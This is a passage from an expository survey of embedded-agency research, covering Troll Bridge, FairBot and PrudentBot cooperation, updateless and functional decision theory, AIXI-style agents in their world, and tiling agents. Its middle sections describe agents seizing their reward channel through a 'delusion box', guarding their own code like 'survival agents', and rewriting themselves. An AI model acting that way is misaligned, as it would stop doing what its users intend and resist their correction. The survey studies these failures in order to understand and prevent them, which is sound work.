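*Troll Bridge* (2019), in which Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, is a problem for the chicken rule itself. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the purely logical version, staying put is worth 0, and crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not. The agent takes the act with the highest value it can prove. Demski chose this type of agent because it is not misled by the usual spurious proofs.

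Let $Q$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the result is worth −10", and suppose that PA proves $Q$ but the agent crosses anyway. The agent must then also have proved a better value for crossing, either 0 or 10. PA therefore proves two different values for an action the agent actually takes, so PA is inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the result is worth −10, so $Q$ is true. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves $\Box Q \to Q$. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $Q$, and the agent doesn't cross.

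Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof, since it can never prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski objects to the reasoning because the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of an explosion, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

When the agent reasons with probabilities, its choice itself is wrong. It now takes the act with the higher expected value, except that a chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing is worth −10. It is certain of whatever it can prove, so it prefers to stay. Only the chicken rule could then make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing is bad would again guarantee that crossing is bad, so by Löb's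 theorem there is such a proof. The sizes of the payoffs hardly matter. If the explosion were worth only −0.000001 and a safe crossing was still worth 10, the agent would refuse to cross, however unlikely it thought it was that its logic was faulty.

Demski argues that exploration fails in the same way if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. He claims that one kind of learning agent, which gradually adjusts its probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, could cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 on every ordinary crossing, until it found the proof and stopped. He leaves out the details of that case, so it is less well supported than the purely logical one. A simple trial-and-error learner that never reasons about proofs will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

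One reader of the post thought the agent was sensible not to cross. It would cross only after proving that crossing was safe, and therefore that its own logic was consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. Demski replied that a chess player considering a queen sacrifice should work out where it leads. She should not reason that only a bad player would make such a move, that a bad player would then play badly afterward, and that the sacrifice must therefore fail. Demski's reply seems right for the probabilistic agent, which could have treated crossing as a gamble. But the reader has a point about the agent that needs proof, because that agent would cross only if its logic were inconsistent.

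All of Demski's versions rely on some form of the chicken rule. With this rule, an agent's reasoning can lead it to refuse to cross a safe bridge, but dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls. Demski considers the possibility that the problem is too hard to solve and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

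The logic that leads the agent to the five can also lead two players to cooperate when they are not exact copies, as they are in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two programs play the dilemma once and each can read the other's source code. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz later showed that two such programs form what he called a program equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. This cooperation is fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect.

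Two programs that simulate each other never finish, so *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. A program called FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

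It isn't obvious what happens when FairBot meets FairBot. Both might find proofs and cooperate, or both might find nothing and defect, and either outcome looks self-consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Each program's code gives one of these two facts:

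$$\Box A \to B, \qquad \Box B \to A.$$

If PA proves "$A$ and $B$", it proves each of them separately, so both programs cooperate, which makes "$A$ and $B$" true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "$A$ and $B$". Both programs find the proof and cooperate. As in the five-and-ten problem, a proof of the sentence would lead the agents to make it true. But here the sentence describes what the programs do, whereas the agent's belief about the ten-dollar bill was true only because its condition was false.

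Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate. The same argument that shows FairBot cooperates with itself also shows that a program that cooperates by default, and defects only if it proves that its opponent will defect, would defect against itself.

FairBots can cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in theories that contradict each other, as long as those theories share enough. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and if PA+1, a stronger theory consisting of PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent would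 defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot needs the stronger theory to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because no proof exists that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. By Gödel's result, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent.

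CliqueBot is Barasz and colleagues' name for the program that cooperates only with identical code. With the payoffs from the twin case (2 dollars each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector while the other gets 0), the programs earn the following amounts.

| Program | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy |
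|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Defecting against CooperateBot may seem mean. Barasz and colleagues reply with a joke about the common cold. A cold virus could mutate into a form that puts its host in hospital, and it "cooperates" by not doing so, but nobody thinks they should return the favour by infecting their friends.

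No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program $X$ one can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except $X$. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense of "best" among programs that, like FairBot and PrudentBot, act only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour, and ran into similar obstacles. Their TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against programs that sensibly defect against DefectBot.

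These programs search an infinite set of proofs, which no computer can do. Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length avoid this problem, and Critch's paper proves one and uses it to show that bounded programs can cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again, as part of an argument that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Barasz and colleagues do not claim that intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in real dilemmas. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even the bounded versions may need impossibly long computations.

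### Choosing a policy instead of an act

A good predictor can still know what an agent will do when the chicken rule or exploration keeps the agent itself from knowing. Like the scientist in MacKay's example, the predictor may also announce its forecast. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent would act as predicted under several forecasts, the predictor can control it by choosing which one to announce. The agent can protect itself by settling on a pattern of responses, or policy, that works to its advantage. This suggests that an agent should evaluate policies rather than single acts.

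In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* posed a problem in which the two differ. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the 10 dollars.

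An agent that pays now loses 10 dollars and gains nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 dollars, compared with zero for refusing. (Nesov's own amounts were 100 and 10,000 dollars, which make paying worth 4,950.) According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, although they would have agreed to the deal beforehand. They therefore have a reason to rewrite themselves before the toss.

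Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent problem without a supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice thinks but can't see her face, then states his probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars whichever card she drew. Bob loses $p^2$ dollars if the card is low and $(1-p)^2$ if it is high, so he does best by stating his actual belief.

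Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will recognise a hidden card as a high one.

| Alice's policy | Loss if the card is low | Loss if the card is high | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Alice does better overall by never showing her card. When she has a low card, this means giving up 25 cents to save 75 cents in a situation she already knows has not occurred.

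Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying Omega and keeping the card hidden. The agent takes the action that its earlier self would have chosen as the response to what it now sees. Dai set out the original version, now called UDT 1.0, in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program $S$ that receives an input $X$, containing all its memories and observations, and has to return an output $Y$. The world is also a program, and it runs $S$ somewhere inside it. The agent may be unsure which program its world is, so it considers a list of them. For each possible output $Y$ it asks how all those programs would run if $S$ returned $Y$ on input $X$, and it returns

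$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E).$$

Here $E$ is a complete account of how all the programs run, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $P_Y(E)$ is the probability the agent gives to $E$ when it supposes that $S$ returns $Y$. The agent does not set a world's probability to zero when it observes something that contradicts that world, so in counterfactual mugging the world in which the coin lands heads stays in the sum. Omega's prediction in that world depends on what $S$ returns in the world where the coin lands tails, so the agent pays.

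An agent using UDT can still learn from what it observes. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one after another from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. Under the scoring rule Dai uses, the best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives. UDT differs from ordinary updating only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes something else.

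In February 2010 Dai found a flaw in his theory. In his example, Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and lets each choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets 10 dollars if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Copy 1 must work out what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

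The repaired version, UDT 1.1, optimises the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it as a formula. For every mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates the expected utility of implementing $f$,

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $M(f,E)$ is the probability of $E$ if the agent implements $f$. It picks the best mapping $f^*$ before looking at its input, and then returns $f^*(X)$. In the copying problem there are four mappings, and two of them give the copies different answers. Both copies pick the same one of these, because they run the same code and break the tie in the same way, and each collects 10 dollars.

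UDT 1.1 is hard to carry out, since even ten possible inputs and two outputs give 1,024 mappings. More seriously, it assumes an earlier self that could foresee every situation. A comment on Nesov's problem illustrates this difficulty by adding a second predictor, No-mega, who pays 100 dollars to agents that would have refused Omega. Before meeting either, an agent that gives probability $q$ to meeting No-mega and $1-q$ to meeting Omega should plan to pay Omega only if $45(1-q)$ exceeds $100q$, that is, if $q$ is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An agent can do this calculation only if its prior included both predictors from the start.

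Demski and Garrabrant consider UDT an elegant answer to a wide range of decision problems, but they think an embedded agent may be unable to meet this requirement. An agent smaller than its world has to be able to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self could not have chosen the right response to possibilities it had not thought of. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which an agent that follows any of several versions of UDT would want its later selves to follow it too.

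### Functional decision theory and its critics

To find $P_Y$ in Dai's formula, the agent has to know how the world would run if $S$ returned $Y$. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" subroutine and acknowledged the gap. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave this step more structure in functional decision theory (FDT) and presented the approach to academic philosophers.

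Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that several physical things may compute. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has computed the agent's function too, so a different output would have meant a different prediction, and the agent takes one box. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares formalize this with the kind of causal diagram that causal decision theorists use, but add a node for the function, with arrows to everything that depends on its output.

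FDT also differs from evidential decision theory (EDT), which counts every correlation between an act and a state. The usual test case is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so EDT seems to recommend against it. But the lesion does not compute the agent's decision function, so FDT permits smoking.

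To evaluate any option it does not end up taking, an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns a value it does not return. This is logically impossible, like 7 being even. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because everything follows from a contradiction, which is how the agent in the five-and-ten problem proved that taking the ten would pay nothing. In a weaker logic, a false statement would not imply everything, but the logic would still need rules for what does follow from a false statement about the agent's own program. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general account of these suppositions. FDT's recommendation is clear when it is obvious what depends on the function, as with an exact twin. In other cases, somebody has to draw the right diagram of what depends on it.

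Critics of functional decision theory have mostly attacked its advice. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see what they contain and is guaranteed 1,000 dollars more if it takes both. Schwarz holds that taking both is rational, although he grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and most of those who take both leave with only a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares would judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, and by that standard taking one box is rational. Defenders of taking both can reply that people who take one box are richer because the predictor offered them more, and that none of them gained anything by leaving the thousand behind.

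In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill objected to FDT with a case in which following it is fatal. An agent must take one of two boxes, the left-hand one for free or the right-hand one for 100 dollars. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has followed the rule of putting a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicts that the agent will take the right-hand one. The agent can see the bomb, along with a note from the predictor saying that she predicted the right-hand box. FDT recommends the left-hand box, and MacAskill thought it plainly irrational to burn to death to save 100 dollars.

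Defenders of FDT answer that agents who follow the theory almost never face this situation. An agent with a policy of taking the left-hand box finds a bomb there once in 10²⁴ cases and saves 100 dollars in all the others. Before the prediction, that is the better policy unless death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. The calculation is correct, but it does not answer MacAskill's question, which is what the agent should do now that it can see the bomb.

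*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a more conciliatory answer. It keeps the recommendations but presents them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory. On this reading, Alice hides her low card because she is following a plan she had good reason to make. This makes the advice easier to accept, but it also concedes much of what the critics wanted, because the theory is no longer a rival account of which act is best given what the agent knows.

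MacAskill also objected that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function, and an appeal to policies does not answer this objection. Suppose two calculators do the same sums, but one shows its answers with the sign reversed. Whether they run the same function depends on how we read their displays. Without a way to settle such questions, FDT cannot determine what would change if the agent's function had a different output. The answer is clear for an exact twin. But a predictor who works from a rough psychological profile computes something that only resembles the agent's function, and FDT has no general rule for how much would then depend on the agent's choice.

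## Placing a universal learner inside its environment, 2011 to 2016

The agents that choose by proof know the program their world runs, whereas AIXI has to learn which world it is in. AIXI's formula still places it outside that world, so nothing in the world can tamper with its percepts, overwrite its code or interrupt its calculation. From 2011, several researchers removed these protections one at a time and worked out how AIXI and similar agents would behave without them.

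### Control over the reward signal

AIXI can get more reward only by acting on its environment, but a robot could also tamper with the wire that carries the reward. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau (2011) built a formal model of this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

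Their "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of the world. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action for the world and a small program $d$ for the box. The world responds to the action with an observation $o$, the box runs $d$ on it, and the agent receives $d(o)$. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. Nobody tells the agent about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be fairly confident that the box exists. They then consider four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but have different aims.

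| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward over a fixed number of future cycles | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Shows itself observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence it can predict |
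| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its world | Avoids using it consistently |

Let $p$ be the reinforcement-learning agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which assumes that the agent gets the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds when $\bar r = 0.5$.

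The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because each cycle of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the goal takes ten cycles to reach but only three to fake, a probability above 1/128 is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that few of its hypotheses predicted, since these rule out the most. It wrote the box's program itself, so faked observations would teach it nothing about the world behind the box, and it has to look at the real ones to learn more. Ring and Orseau argue all this informally, without proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows the true environment. They conclude that such an agent may be the best design for general intelligence. That seems too strong, because an agent that doesn't deceive itself may still have no interest in what its builders want done.

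In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2015) argues that an agent can avoid self-delusion if its utility depends on its model of the environment and not directly on its observations. Such an agent would predict that faking its inputs leaves the world as it was, so it would gain nothing by faking them. This requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts the requirement but points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, and gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

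### Code that the world can change

In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring let agents rewrite their own programs. Such an agent is mortal, in their sense, because it could turn itself into something that no longer pursues its aim. The *Simpleton Gambit* offers an agent more reward than it could get in any other way, provided it first makes itself unable to do anything but repeat one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts the offer if it believes it, and can then do nothing if the offer turns out to be false.

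Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of doing so and judges them by its current utility function. Suppose the agent at the lamp machine could rewrite itself to value every outcome at 1,000 dollars. The rewrite would look excellent if the agent judged the future by the utility function it would have by then. It would look bad by the agent's current utility function, because the rewritten agent would no longer care which button it presses and would earn less money. An agent that could not foresee these effects would have no reason to avoid the rewrite.

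Those effects are hard to foresee because an agent with too much power to reason about itself soon contradicts itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that an agent with too little of this power could not approve even obviously good changes.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, although an infinitely fast machine outside the world still ran the code. They compared the four agents with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. The reinforcement-learning agent behaves just like the survival agent in a special case where its code can only stay as it is or become a simpleton that always does the same thing and sets the box to report zero reward. With its code intact, the agent can use the box to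 give itself the maximum reward in every cycle, so it only has to keep its code intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but it gets no utility from survival alone.

Survival agents can become too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent for one cycle whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. The agent eventually gives up that action for good. If the world later stops deleting the agent for it, the agent will never find out.

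Once the environment can read an agent's code, no single agent can be best in every environment. For any reinforcement-learning agent, one can describe an environment that recognises its program and gives it no reward, but gives every other agent the maximum. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that when the world can also change what an agent remembers, the best behaviour in some environments has to be truly random. For example, suppose an agent has to press each of two buttons once in two cycles, but the world wipes its memory in between. An agent that follows a fixed rule presses the same button twice and always fails, while one that tosses a coin succeeds half the time.

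### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mathematics already had room for the agent's death. Some of the programs in its sum fall into an endless loop and send no more percepts. No general test can identify these programs in advance, so the prior has to include them. As a result, the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies:

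$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

Here $\nu$ is an environment, $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the agent's next action and $e$ is a possible next percept. If the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3 per cent chance of receiving no percept. It acts only in response to percepts, so it would then never act again.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this kind of death has the same value as entering a state it can never leave and in which every reward is zero. The zero doesn't have to be programmed into the agent, because missing futures add nothing to the total reward.

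Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten cycles with a reward of 0.9 in each. Living is worth 9 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth 10 × (−0.1) = −1, but dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. The choice changes because the agent loses the constant only in the cycles it lives through. In an ordinary decision problem, every plan loses the same total, so the subtraction doesn't affect the choice.

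The general results assume that the agent already knows its environment and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. If no reward is ever negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would end itself once it became capable of doing so. They also admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

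AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is, and surviving in a dangerous world leads it to underestimate the danger. Suppose an agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk of death in every cycle. It initially puts its risk of dying in the next cycle at 5 per cent. Each cycle it survives multiplies its odds that the world is dangerous by 0.9. After 20 cycles it puts the risk at about 1 per cent, and after 50 at about 0.05 per cent, even if the world is dangerous and the true risk is still 10 per cent.

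The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, since survival is evidence of safety. But only its own death could be decisive evidence of danger, and it cannot observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, along the course of action it actually follows, tends to zero even in a computable environment where the true risk does not. AIXI becomes convinced that it will live forever, though it may still believe that other actions would kill it. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never collects the misleading evidence that surviving a jump would provide.

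### An agent computed by its world

In all these models, the agent's computation still takes place outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012) removed this last separation between agent and world in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

Orseau and Ring combined two existing ideas. Shane Legg had defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI scores highest on this measure, although it would compute forever and never act. Under Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", the goal is instead to find the best program that a particular machine can run. Orseau and Ring's agent works within limits on time and memory, and it outputs both an action and the program it will run next.

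They then moved this program into the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment decides what the next program will actually be. Separate actions and observations then become unnecessary, because the world can write anything it likes straight into the agent's memory. Finally, the environment also runs the program, so its own physics determines how much computing the agent gets. The best agent of bounded length is

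$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1),$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, and $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of programs at most $l$ bits long. The limit $l$ is the number of bits that programmers are willing to write, and it applies only at the start.
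- $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step $t$, and $\Pi$ is the set of all possible contents. The sequence $\pi_{<t}$ holds the contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes step $t$.
- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world produces the contents $\pi_t$ after the earlier ones. It stands for the true environment or for the best available model of it.
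- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the history up to step $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight that this step receives. The weights of all steps add up to 1.
- $V$ is the expected total of weighted utility still to come. The formula defines it as the average of the next step's utility plus the value of everything after that.
- $\pi^*$ is the initial program with the highest value.

Unlike AIXI's formula, which maximises over every action, this one maximises only once, over the initial program, and after that the world simply runs.

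Orseau and Ring illustrate it with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, such as John Conway's Game of Life. The agent's initial program is a square patch of cells. One pattern inside the patch is its "heart", and utility is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy it. The best initial patch is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may have to detect and avoid gliders. The patch need not contain the utility function. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, or blend into its surroundings until it has no clear boundary.

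Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach assumes a designer outside the world, who can easily compare the possible initial programs by asking how the world would go with each. An agent that is already running has to compare its own options from inside the world, which is where the five-and-ten problem arises. Orseau and Ring partly anticipate this objection. They write that only whoever sets the initial program, such as a programmer, makes a genuine choice, and add that programmers are part of the environment too. They also count it as an advantage that their definition avoids self-reference. The best program will deal with self-reference to the extent that doing so helps it, but the definition doesn't show how.

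Wyeth and Hutter, whose joint AIXI departs much less from the original, grant that the definition seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their complaint is fair. In the Game of Life, a block of four live cells on an otherwise empty grid never changes, so if such a block counts as a heart, it gets a perfect score by doing nothing. Whether the best program is intelligent depends entirely on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring say that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$.

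### The anvil

The definition of space-time embedding leaves open how a learner could discover that it is part of its world. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a robot that runs some approximation of AIXI and wonders what would happen if it dropped an anvil on its own computer. A program in its sum can describe the robot's body in full detail, including the computer, but the actions still come from outside that program. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which the crushed computer was choosing its actions. According to Yudkowsky, it might drop the anvil to see what happens.

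AIXI can still represent some of the danger. Its hypotheses include worlds that send no more percepts once the anvil has fallen, which is death as Martin and colleagues define it, and worlds in which its commands have no effect from then on. If rewards are positive, either kind would make the anvil look like a bad idea. AIXI could also learn from smaller accidents that damage to a certain box is followed by low reward, but only as an unexplained regularity. A person who understands that thinking happens in the brain can conclude that an anvil, a drug and a fever are all dangerous without trying any of them. AIXI cannot reach that conclusion in the same way, because no program in its sum contains AIXI's own calculation.

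### Bridge hypotheses

In a series of essays that began in 2013, Rob Bensinger, working with Yudkowsky's ideas, called the missing ability "naturalized induction". He wanted a learning method that treats the learner, its data and its hypotheses as physical parts of the world it is learning about.

Such a learner's data are experiences, such as "green", but its theory of the world describes only physical states, such as voltages in a chip. It needs a bridge hypothesis to link the two, for example that it sees green whenever a particular memory cell holds a 1. The learner assigns probabilities to pairs, each consisting of a physical theory and a bridge hypothesis.

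Ordinary Solomonoff induction has a kind of bridge. A program that predicts the learner's percepts by simulating the whole universe also needs instructions for finding those percepts in the simulation. If the learner could be in any of about a million equally simple places, these instructions take about 20 bits and reduce the program's weight by a factor of about a million. But the instructions specify only where to find the percepts, not that the learner's reasoning also happens there, so they give the learner no reason to protect that place.

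The learner must also be able to revise its bridge. If someone puts a green filter over the robot's camera, the robot should conclude that its connection to the lamp has changed, not the lamp. It should also be able to predict the filter's effect in advance, as well as how a new camera or damage to its memory would change its experiences. With a fixed bridge it could do none of this. Bensinger's essays clarified the problem but did not supply an algorithm. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory, approaches the problem in terms of which computations the universe is running.

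### Goals in a replaced model

A learner that improves its model of the world may also lose the concepts that defined its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

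AIXI avoids such crises because its goal concerns only its reward signal, which stays the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, which the agent may learn to manipulate. Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box ties utility to the agent's model of the world, so the agent can face a crisis whenever it replaces that model.

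De Blanc translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. If $U$ gives a utility to each state of the old model, and a map $\phi$ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, then the utility of a new state $s$ is $U(\phi(s))$. The map may be uncertain and spread one new state over several old ones. To find it, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models correspond as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would have made in the first model. Both models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see.

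De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the two corridors and improved them step by step. Different runs often got stuck at different answers, but the best of ten matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal is to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is the desired result.

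This case is easy because the right-hand end looks the same to the agent in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell of four, the same map would give full utility to the second cell of five and about half to the middle one. It is hard to say whether that is what the agent wanted all along. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and is impractical for large ones. He suggests that researchers also study how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

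## Trusting a successor or a future self, 2012 to 2025

De Blanc's agent had to carry its goal from one model of the world to another. An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to continue its work, has the harder task of deciding beforehand whether the new program's reasoning and choices will serve the original agent's goals.

Demski's 2024 project description, *Seeking collaborators*, uses "predecessor" for the agent that considers making a change and "successor" for the agent it might change. They are usually the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if a predecessor and successor that both have these properties will never change those properties. The properties then repeat from one agent to the next, like the pattern on a tiled floor.

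Much of the work on tiling came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, motivates the work by noting that agents that can improve themselves may come to far surpass human intelligence, so it matters whether the resulting agents still serve human interests.

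### Judging an agent whose actions one cannot predict

The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If they could have worked out its moves in their heads, they would have played as well as it did. They relied instead on the more abstract belief that the machine was searching well for winning moves. The reference entry *Vingean reflection* uses this case to illustrate its subject, which is reasoning about a thinking system, perhaps oneself, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge.

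A predecessor needs an argument that covers all its successor's actions at once, based on how the successor chooses them, because simulating the successor in every situation is impractical. A full simulation takes at least as much computation as the successor's own thinking, so a predecessor that could run one would have little need for the successor. The successor will also see things that its predecessor has not seen. With only thirty on-off sensors, it could receive more than a billion different readings at a single moment.

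### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem with agents that act only on proofs. They refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. In outline, the predecessor takes an action only if it can prove, in some theory $T$ such as Peano arithmetic (PA), that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the agent's goal or makes no difference to it.

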